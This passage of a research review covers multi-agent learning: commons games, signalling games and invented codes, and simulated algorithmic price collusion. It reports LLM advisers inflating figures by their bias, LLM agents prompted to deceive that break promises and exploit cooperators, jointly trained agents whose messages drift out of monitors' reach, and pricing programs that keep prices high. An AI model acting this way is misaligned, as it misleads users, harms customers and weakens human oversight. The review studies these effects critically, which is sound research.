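The agreement therefore offers a possible explanation of human behaviour, since a group whose members dislike falling behind could produce this pattern. Hughes and colleagues claim no more than this, and say that other mechanisms might also fit. Some evidence for the motive comes from outside the model. On a seven-point scale, people rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous.

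Even so, the experiment could not separate reputation from information. Colours and bars let players judge one another, but they also make it easier to see whose turn it is. People with no interest in their reputations might still take turns more smoothly with the display. One way to separate the two would be to show contributions under labels that change every few seconds, so that players know how much cleaning is going on but can't track what any one person has done.

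The agreement is very weak evidence about deployed AI. Researchers made the agents care about falling behind and gave them the figures on who had contributed. Whether a company's agent has anything similar depends on how the company built it, and the behaviour of 120 people in London is no evidence about that. A developer training several agents for a shared task might still find the penalty worth trying. LLM agents are already trained, so researchers have to test them separately in commons games.

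### The case for richer worlds

*Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) defends the use of richer environments such as Clean Up, even though a payoff table has fewer assumptions to get wrong. It points out that the rules in long-lasting fisheries mostly concern where, when and how people may fish, and seldom how much. A table with one row for cooperating and one for defecting cannot represent such rules. Nor could it have shown that people in Clean Up chose to take turns rather than divide the river.

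They also borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where you know every option and consequence in advance, and large worlds, where you have to leave some decisions until they arise. Payoff tables describe small worlds, so they suit decisions that people can plan, but they leave out exploration and practice.

In one experiment that Hertz and colleagues review, Raphael Köster and colleagues put agents in a world with a poisonous berry whose effects came too late for the agents to identify the cause. The agents learned to avoid the berry once the game marked anyone who ate it and rewarded others for punishing them. Adding a taboo against a harmless berry helped further, because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing and obeying rules. The extra taboo would be wasteful in a table where "punish" is a move that anyone can make, because agents would gain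 nothing from practice.

This is a good reason to use such worlds to find possibilities that a simpler model would miss, but a weaker reason to trust them about people. Hertz and colleagues acknowledge that the environments are too complicated for formal mathematical analysis, so nobody can prove how far a result extends in the way Räz did for the predators and prey. They also say that selfish learners, like the selfish players of game theory, fail to cooperate where people would until researchers add a social motive. Researchers have made agents cooperate in Clean Up by adding a dislike of inequality, a desire to influence others, a tendency to imitate kindness or a concern for reputation. Because so many different additions produce cooperation, the success of any one of them is not much evidence that it explains why people cooperate.

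The anonymity experiment was an attempt at a better test, because most of the rival motives do not depend on knowing who is who. A stronger test would fix the model first and then use it to predict something nobody has yet measured in people. Hughes and colleagues say in one place that they constructed their model to capture the human result and in another that the model predicted it, and a prediction would be considerably stronger evidence.

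Communication would be a hard case to try. Hertz and colleagues report that people sharing a resource cooperate much better when they can talk, even if nobody can enforce a promise. They also report that no model with reinforcement learners explains why. Talking might help people coordinate, build trust or put pressure on one another. Models that each include a different one of these effects should make different predictions about which conversations help, and researchers could test those predictions on new groups.

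## Signalling games and invented languages

The agents in Clean Up have no language. To study how agents could acquire one, researchers mostly use the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender sees an object and sends a symbol that has no meaning yet. The receiver sees the symbol and tries to pick the object, and both get a reward if the pick is right. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications on the languages that artificial agents develop and credits this game with shaping the field.

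### Two objects and two symbols

Suppose the objects are a circle and a square, equally likely, and the symbols are X and Y. The sender needs a rule for which symbol to send for each object, and the receiver needs a rule for which object to pick for each symbol. Each has four possible rules, which makes sixteen pairs. Two pairs always succeed because both agents use X for circle and Y for square, or both use the reverse. Two always fail because the receiver swaps the sender's two meanings. The other twelve succeed half the time, because the sender sends the same symbol whatever it sees or the receiver picks the same object whatever it receives.

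Reward alone can lead the players to a working code. The sender has a bag for each object, containing one X ticket and one Y ticket. The receiver has a bag for each symbol, containing one circle ticket and one square ticket. Each player draws at random from the matching bag, and after a success adds another ticket of the kind it drew. Suppose the first object is a circle, the sender draws X, and the receiver draws the circle. There is now a two-in-three chance that the sender will send X for a circle, and the same chance that the receiver will answer X with the circle.

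That also makes Y the better signal for a square. The receiver picks the square one time in two after Y, but only one time in three after X. Y is therefore more likely to get the next ticket, and it gradually comes to mean square. If the first success had involved Y, the two signals would probably have ended up with each other's meanings.

The players can also settle on a useless code. If the sender always sends X and the receiver always picks the circle, they succeed half the time. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the receiver learns nothing from X and would ignore any other symbol. Game theorists call this babbling, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that it is always an equilibrium when sending a message carries no penalty. Babbling can even look like success, since the same two players score 90% if nine objects in ten are circles.

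In most recent experiments the players are neural networks. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Mortensen, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the messages start out meaningless and researchers train both networks on whether the receiver picked correctly.

### What a high score leaves open

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt an experiment by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues that used photographs of 463 kinds of thing, such as beavers and bayonets. The sender and receiver saw the same two photographs, and the sender sent one of 100 symbols to indicate the target. In a harder version, the receiver saw photographs of a different beaver and bayonet, which should have forced the agents to communicate about beavers in general. Lazaridou and colleagues had reported preliminary evidence that the symbols stood for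 concepts in this version.

Bouchacourt and Baroni tested the trained agents on pairs of random noise, where guessing succeeds 50% of the time. Agents from the easier game picked the target 95% of the time, and agents from the harder game 87%. Noise doesn't depict any objects, so the agents must have been using something else. When the researchers swapped which noise input was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. The symbols apparently expressed some low-level comparison between the two inputs. This result overturned the belief that agents who succeed with photographs of objects have learned words for those objects.

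Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, asked whether invented codes have the structure of language. An English speaker who knows "blue" and "circle" can describe a blue circle without having seen one. To look for this ability, they used 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw an object. The other had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

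| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answerer remembers earlier round | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. That works perfectly for objects that already have a pair, but not for new ones. With twelve symbols, the answerer could have used one for each colour, shape and style, but it still didn't, because a symbol could mean one thing in the first round and another in the second. Each question symbol came to stand for an attribute, and each answer for a value of that attribute, only after the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. They made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't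 show how much each contributed.

*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) reviews an influential later experiment, from 2020, in which codes without this structure generalized to new objects just as well as codes with it. Two years later, Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith traced that result to the standard measure of structure, which gives a misleadingly low score to codes with several forms for one meaning. Once they allowed for such variation, structured codes did generalize better. According to Galke and Raviv, the most reliable way to get structured codes is to reset some of the agents periodically, so that they have to learn the code afresh, as children do.

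### Long words for common things

In every human language that linguists have studied, common words tend to be short. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, gave a speaker network 1,000 inputs to name, and it used the longest messages for the most common inputs. The most common input came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often. With an alphabet of 40 symbols and a limit of 30 symbols per message, the average message, weighted by frequency of use, was 29.40 symbols long. The same average is 3.68 for common English words and would have been 2.29 for the best possible code.

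Longer messages were easier for the listener network to tell apart, even before any training, and the speaker lost no reward by using them. When Chaabouni and colleagues subtracted a small amount of reward for every symbol, the average message length fell to 7.22 symbols and common inputs got shorter messages. A follow-up, *LazImpa* (2020), penalized the speaker for length and also trained the listener to guess the meaning before the message ended. The resulting code was as efficient as natural language.

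Some theorists had argued that common words could be short without any pressure to save effort, because even random typing produces this pattern. Untrained speaker networks behaved like random typists, but training them to communicate destroyed the pattern. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that any working code will have it. It doesn't show that saving effort made common human words short, although Chaabouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also preferred longer words when length carried no penalty.

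The best code also depends on the channel. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) randomly blanked out symbols before they reached the listener. The agents learned to send redundant messages, so the listener could often pick the right picture from the symbols that remained. Penalizing message length in that setting might remove redundancy the agents need.

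### Signals without listeners

In a pure signalling game, agents need a shared code to score well. When they can also earn rewards by acting, they can score well without one, and *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) warns that a receiver may ignore even very informative messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which messages are related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does.

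In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of agents on payoff tables like the one for the prisoner's dilemma, but with new random numbers every round, so that the agents' interests partly overlapped and partly conflicted. Both agents saw the payoffs and exchanged messages before acting. One agent appeared to announce its next move, and the usual measure of consistency between messages and actions was 0.202 in the smallest games. When the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, the senders' consistency was still 0.198, even though the receivers could not have learned anything from the messages.

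Each agent's messages were correlated with its actions by accident, because it used the same internal layers to choose both. Consistency between the two fell to 0.028 when the researchers gave messages a separate network. They also changed individual messages and recorded whether the other agent's choice changed. The message made almost no difference in 89.3% of games where each agent had two actions, and in 99.9% of games where each had eight. The agents could already predict each other about as well from the payoffs, without the messages.

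Lowe and colleagues don't expect this accident to be common, but anyone who reports that agents communicate can run the same test. Switching the channel off is a worse test, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the earlier messages were meaningless.

### When interests conflict

A sender whose interests differ from the receiver's has a reason to mislead, which gives the receiver a reason to ignore the messages. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) reports that selfish agents failed to negotiate using a channel that let them send arbitrary symbols without penalty, while agents that also valued their partner's reward used the channel effectively.

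Between these extremes, theory predicts vague messages. In a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action as close as possible to that number, but the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount, say 0.1. Exact reports can't be an equilibrium, because if the receiver believed them, the sender would add 0.1 to each. The receiver would learn to subtract it, and the sender would then add more.

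A vague report can. Suppose the sender says only "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who knows that the number is exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 0.3 it prefers "low", and above 0.3 "high". In general, an equilibrium with N such words exists only if

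2bN(N − 1) < 1.

This allows seven words at b = 0.01 and two at b = 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, only babbling is left.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls this "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed". The limit holds for agents in equilibrium, but learning agents don't have to be in one. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a Q-learning sender whose receiver always makes the best response to the sender's current code. They proved that no code is stable when the two have conflicting interests. In their simulations, the sender used one message for all high numbers and nearly exact messages for low ones. It kept inflating the nearly exact messages and the receiver kept adjusting, yet both did better than in the best equilibrium. Even with identical interests, the code was not always perfect, because the sender's random experiments made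 the receiver cautious about every message.

Language models also reveal more than the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in the sender's position and told them the number, the payoffs and the bias. The models' messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as messages in the most informative equilibrium would. The models typically announced the true number plus the bias, so with b = 0.12 and a true number of 0.40, the message would be 0.52. Telling them to be honest or to maximize their payoff made very little difference. Some could have been strategically vague, since the models built for step-by-step reasoning named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages when the prompt specified how many intervals to use. The other models almost never did.

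These messages are informative, but they are not honest. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured information with a decoder fitted to each model's messages, so the decoder could subtract the bias. A customer who took 0.52 at face value would choose exactly what the sender wanted. The receiver in the Q-learning study has a similar advantage because it has access to the sender's code at every moment. Both studies show that a biased adviser can be very informative to someone who knows how it exaggerates, but most users of a recommendation system don't know this.

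### Agents that already have a language

LLM agents don't need to invent words, but a group of them may still need to agree on which to use. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether groups of 24 to 200 agents could do this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). In each round, two agents picked a name from the same list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups converged on one name. Some names won more often than others, even where single agents had shown no preference between them, and a minority that always picked a new name could switch the group to it.

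This is evidence that deployed agents can form group-wide habits that nobody designed. It also means that testing agents one at a time may not reveal which habit a group will form. But the researchers supplied the names and rewarded matching, so the agents were agreeing on a choice, as drivers agree on a side of the road, rather than inventing a language.

A shared language doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, play thirty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with and without messages. Software reversed 10% of moves at random, so an agent couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate. Agents with a neutral prompt resumed cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. Messages let them explain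 a reversed move and say what they would do next. They broke only 1.1% of their promises to cooperate. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of theirs, and their partners stopped cooperating.

The effect was different in a four-player game modelled on Clean Up, where nobody can exclude a cheat from the harvest. The table gives average points per round for one deceptive agent and three agents with a benevolent prompt.

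| | Silent | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |

The deceptive agent often promised to clean while it harvested, and the others cleaned more than they did without communication. The group's total rose slightly, but the deceptive agent took more than the whole gain, leaving the others with less. Whether talk helps cooperators seems to depend on whether they can withhold cooperation from a liar. The evidence comes from one model and two games, and the researchers wrote the deception into the prompt, so it cannot be used to estimate how often deployed agents would lie.

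### Facebook's negotiating bots

In 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they invented a secret language. The bots came from *Deal or No Deal?*, a study by Mike Lewis and colleagues in which agents bargained over books, hats and balls. The researchers trained them to imitate human negotiators and then rewarded them for good deals. When both agents kept learning from each other, their messages drifted from English into lines that kept repeating "to me". The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept one agent fixed while the other learned.

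Signalling experiments make this drift unsurprising. Nothing in the reward for a good deal favours English, just as nothing in the circle-and-square game favours X over Y. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the study, also worked on the experiments by Kottur and colleagues, and his co-author Yann Dauphin worked on those by Lowe and colleagues. "Secret" is the wrong word, because nobody had rewarded the bots for hiding anything. "Language" is also doubtful, since according to Mortensen no experiment by 2024 had even tried to recreate human language as a whole.

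The concern behind the headlines is still reasonable. If developers train language models together for a shared reward and do nothing to keep their messages readable, the messages could drift in the same way, and people who monitor the models would lose a source of information. This drift requires training, so it is less of a worry for agents whose parameters stay fixed while they talk. Galke and Raviv point out that language models learn how long their messages should be from human text and human ratings, so there is little reason to expect them to give common things the longest names.

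A strange transcript is not enough to show that agents have a private code. The repeated "to me" may have carried information about the deal to the other bot, or it may have been a by-product of training, like the apparent announcements in the random-payoff games. To find out, you would vary the number of repetitions and see whether the other bot's offer changed.

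## Pricing algorithms in a simulated duopoly

Unlike players who share a code in a signalling game, two sellers who coordinate to keep prices high gain at their customers' expense. Antitrust policy mainly targets explicit agreements, so software that learned to keep prices high without one could legally harm customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would do this in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge high prices, and when the researchers forced one to undercut the other, the other responded in a way that looked like punishment.

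The claim that "learning agents collude" rests largely on this experiment and its successors. The high prices and the supposed punishment need separate checks, because the prices could be robust even if punishment doesn't explain them.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Each seller makes one product at a cost of 1 per unit, and both set their prices at the same moment in every period. Customers choose between the two products or buy neither. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

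q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / (e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1),

with μ = 0.25. The 2 stands for the quality of the products, and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. A smaller μ would make customers quicker to switch to the cheaper product. When both sellers charge 1.78, each sells to 41% of customers and 17% buy nothing. If one seller cuts its price to 1.60, its share rises to 59% and its rival's falls to 29%.

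A seller's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The table shows what each seller earns per period if both charge the same price. The learned price comes from a replication in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026).

| | Price | Profit per seller | Collusion index | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0 | 0% |
| Learned | 1.78 | 0.322 | 0.67 | 86% |
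| Monopoly | 1.93 | 0.338 | 1 | 100% |

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and the monopoly price maximizes the sellers' combined profit. The collusion index measures how far the average price has moved from one to the other:

(average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473).

The profit gain measures how far profit has risen from the competitive level toward the monopoly level, and the price index does the same for price. Researchers sometimes use the same name for both measures, though their values can differ a lot. Profit rises more slowly as the price nears the monopoly level, so a price two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level brings most of the extra profit. The 85% profit gain that Calvano and colleagues report and the price index of 0.67 in the replication therefore describe almost the same outcome.

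### How the programs learn

Each seller is a Q-learner that can choose among 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. It remembers only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It keeps an estimate Q(s, p) for each situation s and each price p, or 3,375 estimates in all. After each period the program updates one of them:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

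The learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78, and one seller's program estimates the value of charging 1.78 again at 6.00, higher than its estimate for any other price. It charges 1.78 and earns 0.322. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.322 + 0.95 × 6.00), or about 6.003. If both sellers kept charging 1.78 forever, the correct value would be 0.322/0.05 = 6.44, and the program would need about 90 such updates to close half the gap.

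The programs experiment less and less as time passes. In period t, each picks a random price with probability

e^(−βt),

where β is 0.000004 in the main experiment. The share of random prices is still 67% after 100,000 periods but only 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues stopped each run when neither program had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods. The programs had no information about demand, exchanged no messages and had no goal except their own profit.

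Across 1,000 runs, the average profit gain was 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% for 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. In about two-thirds of the main runs, both sellers settled on constant prices, and in the rest they repeated a short cycle of prices.

### The forced price cut

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for cases where a price cut would be unprofitable because the other seller would respond by lowering its own price for a while. High prices alone don't show collusion in this sense, because the sellers may have failed to notice that a cut would be profitable.

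To find out which was happening, Calvano and colleagues took programs that had finished learning and forced one to undercut the other for a single period, by the amount that would earn it the most in that period. They then let both programs follow their learned strategies again. The rival lowered its price, and both programs gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods.

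With prices at 1.78, for example, a seller that cuts to about 1.60 raises its profit from 0.32 to 0.35 for one period. The rival then drops to about 1.54. If both charge that price in the next period, each earns about 0.25, so the seller that cut first has already lost more than twice what it gained. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut its price ended up worse off overall.

Other results pointed to punishment. After a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues thought a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not do this. Profits also depended on the conditions that make punishment work. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that future losses mattered much less, the profit gain fell to 16%. Programs without memory can't react to a rival's cut, and they gained only slightly more than the coarse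 grid of prices would produce by itself.

### Changing the market

Calvano and colleagues varied many features of the market, one at a time.

| Change | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs halved | 76% |
| Random changes in demand | 70–80% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| 100 prices instead of 15 | 70% |

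This is fairly good evidence of robustness, but the researchers tested each change separately, and a real market would have several at once. The signs of punishment were less robust than the profits. When a seller entered and left the market, the programs reached an equilibrium in fewer than 10% of runs, and price cuts were often profitable.

The result for 100 prices is also less certain than it looks. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used that many, the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.24, which corresponds to a profit gain of roughly 37%. With 200 prices it was 0.23. Prices were above the competitive level in both their experiment and the original one, but differences in training may explain why the results disagree on how far above. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after 2 million periods. A program with 100 prices has a million estimates to learn, so it could update each only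 about twice on average. The original team continued training until the programs' choices were stable.

In 2021, Timo Klein changed the timing so that sellers took turns setting prices. Q-learners still ended up pricing above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that these Q-learners learned to follow cycles in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one of them raises its price again.

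### Changing the learners

High prices depend much more on how the programs learn. A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it charged, so charging 1.78 gives it no information about what 1.60 would have earned. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes instead updated the estimate for every price in every period, including prices the seller had not tried. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that this lowered prices to the competitive level when the programs maximized only current profit. Such programs give no weight to later punishment, so the high prices they reached without the additional updates must have come from a lack of information about what a price cut would earn.

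Prices also depend on how much the algorithms explore. In 2023, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin traced high prices to insufficient exploration. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) that a 2024 follow-up found no collusion among Q-learners that explored enough.

Other learning rules have produced both high and competitive prices. Karsten Hansen and colleagues used programs that favour prices whose profits are high or still uncertain. These programs can't punish, but they sometimes tried similar prices at the same time, which was enough to keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues proved in 2024 that a family of algorithms which choose actions by their average past payoff reaches the competitive outcome in some pricing games. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) summarize that proof in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free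 Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They also point to algorithms that guarantee "no swap regret", which by their definition do not collude. The guarantee means that a seller looking back could not have earned noticeably more by replacing one price with another every time it had used the first.

Like Räz's proof about predators and prey, such results cover cases that nobody has simulated. They also show that not every algorithm that learns from profit will push prices up.

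### How long it takes

A million periods would be more than a century if prices changed once an hour. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that this was slow and guessed that better algorithms would learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested that guess with neural networks in the same market. When a network learns about charging 1.78, it also adjusts its estimates for nearby prices, whereas a Q-learner learns about each price separately.

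The networks could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or almost six years of hourly price changes. But the average profit gain was only about 30%, less than two sellers would gain by picking prices at random, since most of the permitted range is above the competitive price. Researchers should therefore check whether the networks had also learned to make price cuts unprofitable.

The forced price cut was unprofitable in 36% of Frick's tests. This is weak evidence of collusion, because the share was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. Better evidence comes from one successful run that Frick examined closely, in which the sellers returned to a high price after a small deviation but settled near the competitive price after a large one. Because the response depended on the size of the deviation, it looks more like a learned rule than a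 simple return to the usual price would. Faster collusion is therefore possible, but it was neither strong nor reliable in this experiment.

### The 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the punishment explanation by training 1,024 new pairs of Q-learners, then freezing them so that further learning couldn't affect the measurements. The original pattern replicated, so a bug or a lucky choice of runs doesn't explain it. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to normal in 1,006, after about five periods on average. The cut lost money in 92% of pairs.

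Next they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for a period. The rival could have kept its own price and sold more, but in 960 pairs it cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and both sellers later returned to their usual prices. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had found the same thing in 2024. The programs' response is evidently not specific to price cuts. It could still be punishment, as the audit acknowledges, because a strategy may treat any departure from the usual prices as a breach.

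The audit also covered the return to high prices. Two frozen programs that remember one period always respond to the same two prices in the same way. From any starting prices, they follow a fixed route that must end in constant prices or a repeating cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the routes from all 225 combinations of starting prices. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every route ended in the same constant prices or the same cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. The recovery is therefore no evidence that the programs were ending a punishment and resuming cooperation. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 92% of their runs, but they took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

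Some of this recovery requires no training. When the auditors filled the programs' tables with random numbers, prices still recovered after 70% of forced cuts, though they took 14 periods instead of 5. Training raised the recovery rate to 99%.

But programs that punish can also reach the same outcome from every starting position. For example, two prisoner's dilemma players who use win-stay, lose-shift return to mutual cooperation from any position. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects once gains 1 point, then loses 2 in a round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. This makes defecting unprofitable if the chance of another round is at least 50%. The audit's map of routes therefore removes one piece of evidence for punishment but doesn't show that the programs don't punish.

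The small price cuts that led to larger ones are also weaker evidence than they seemed. Each program's table has a separate entry for every situation, so prices can jump around on their way back, and overshooting rules out only a smooth return. Calvano and colleagues note that, averaged over runs, the programs' prices away from their usual path are fairly competitive. These low prices might be left over from early training, when each program faces a rival that picks prices at random. Against such a rival, the best of the 15 prices is 1.58, whatever happened in the previous period. If many entries still reflect that stage, almost any disturbance will send prices down before they recover.

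### Pairing programs with strangers

If a program has learned a general strategy for colluding, the strategy should work with other partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched their frozen programs with partners from other training runs, in 2,000 random combinations. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the two programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Collusion therefore failed because the new pairs lacked a shared way of reaching a price and staying there, not because the programs had learned to charge different prices.

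Calvano and colleagues had already tried rematching, but they let the programs keep learning. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. The two results are consistent, since an average price at an index of 0.134 corresponds to a profit gain of about 22%. Programs barely coordinate with a new partner at first, but they soon do so again if they can keep learning.

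Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues had also rematched frozen programs, in a version with 20 prices, and found that prices returned to the competitive level on average. But when they limited each program's memory to its own last price, the programs still colluded with programs they hadn't trained with. These programs couldn't detect whether the other seller had cut its price, so in that version at least, high prices can't have depended on retaliation.

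Rematching rules out a strategy that carries over to new partners, but it doesn't show how the original partners kept their prices high. They could still have an arrangement that works only between them. The auditors also paired each program with a scripted seller that starts at a high price and switches permanently to the competitive price after its rival's first cut. Of the 2,048 programs, 77% undercut this seller within four periods and triggered the permanent punishment. They had evidently not learned that undercutting is dangerous in general. But they may also have been in situations they had rarely encountered in training, so this test also provides little evidence of how they behave with their own partners.

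Two further checks are less important. The programs' responses had little relation to the most profitable immediate reply, but a punishment need not maximize immediate profit. The auditors also wrote punishing strategies by hand and stored them in the same kind of table that the Q-learners used. The strategies worked as intended, so the Q-learners' limited memory did not prevent them from learning to punish.

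### A better plan than a single cut

The most damaging test keeps the original partners and measures how much a seller could gain if it knew exactly how its partner would respond. With the partner's strategy held fixed, the seller has 15 choices in each of 225 situations, and a computer can find the best plan exactly. That plan may involve several price changes in a row, for example to steer the partner towards prices that are easy to undercut again.

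On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than the seller's learned strategy. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already earning as much as they could, and only one pair consisted of two such programs. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy loses money, but a seller with a better plan would not return to it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting and never discover the better plan. Each program's estimates are about right for the prices that normally occur, but it has no recent data on other prices.

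This seems to contradict the original experiment. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their runs each program was playing a best response to the other along its usual path, and that the average program lost only 0.2% by not doing so. The two results can be reconciled if, as the audit interprets it, the original calculation checked whether a seller could gain by changing one price and then returning to its learned strategy. The original article supports this reading, because it says the calculation meant solving a system of linear equations. Finding the best plan involves choosing the best price in every situation, which makes the equations nonlinear.

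Training may account for some of the difference. The auditors gave every pair 2 million periods and restarted the market every 10,000, whereas the original programs played without interruption until they were stable. When the auditors followed the original rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, but that figure comes from only five pairs, too few to estimate the typical gain. An obvious next step is to run the exact calculation on a thousand pairs trained by the original rule.

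### Genuine or spurious collusion

The original team had anticipated part of this dispute. In their 2020 article they criticized an earlier experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which learning programs restricted their output even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Punishment can't deter such programs, so they had probably just failed to learn the best strategy. In 2023 the team called collusion genuine if sellers keep prices high because a cut would not pay, and spurious if a cut would pay but the sellers haven't learned that. They classified their own result as genuine, citing how the programs responded to forced price cuts and the fall in profits when programs give less weight to the future.

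Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that, by that definition, the collusion is genuine with respect to a single price cut but spurious with respect to the best plan. This seems right for the programs they tested. How much it matters depends on the rival. One that experiments with one-period discounts would learn to leave prices alone, but one that can study the program's behaviour and plan ahead would learn to exploit it.

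The punishment explanation still has the advantage of predicting that high prices will disappear when sellers have no memory or little concern for the future, as they mostly did in the original experiment. The audit kept memory and δ fixed, so it doesn't test its own explanation against these results. One test would be to repeat the search for the best plan at several values of δ. If low prices after a cut help keep prices high, this effect should weaken as δ falls. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza describe another way for prices to stay high without punishment, in which learning together makes the errors in two programs' estimates correlated. But their programs had no memory, so their account doesn't explain why memory made such a difference in the original market.

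A more direct approach is to remove the retaliation and see whether prices fall. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) penalized programs for behaving differently after a rival's deviation than after cooperation, and reported much less collusion. However, their method also steers the programs towards the competitive outcome, so the result doesn't show that retaliation had kept prices high. An experiment with the penalty alone would be more informative.

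### Would anyone choose these programs?

In the original experiment, both sellers use the same algorithm with the same settings. Real competitors choose their software separately, each trying to maximize its own profit. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues argued in 2022 that firms might not choose Q-learning under these conditions, since a firm could earn more by exploiting a rival that uses it.

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied the choice of pricing program as a game. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the 1,000 programs by how well they colluded and resisted exploitation. Each seller then chose a type of program and how fast it should adapt to a new rival. The chosen programs played 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

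When both sellers had costs of 1, some equilibria of this game were collusive, with a profit gain of about 70% in one and 50% in another. Sensible firms could therefore deploy programs that collude, even if the programs had not practiced against each other for millions of rounds. When one seller's costs were 20% lower, collusion largely disappeared, because the lower-cost seller did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 76% with an even larger difference in costs, but their sellers could not choose their programs. Luo and colleagues also looked for credible threats, meaning punishments that the punisher would have good reason to carry out, and found none between the trained programs. This agrees with the audit and shows that prices can stay high when sellers choose between strategies, even without such threats.

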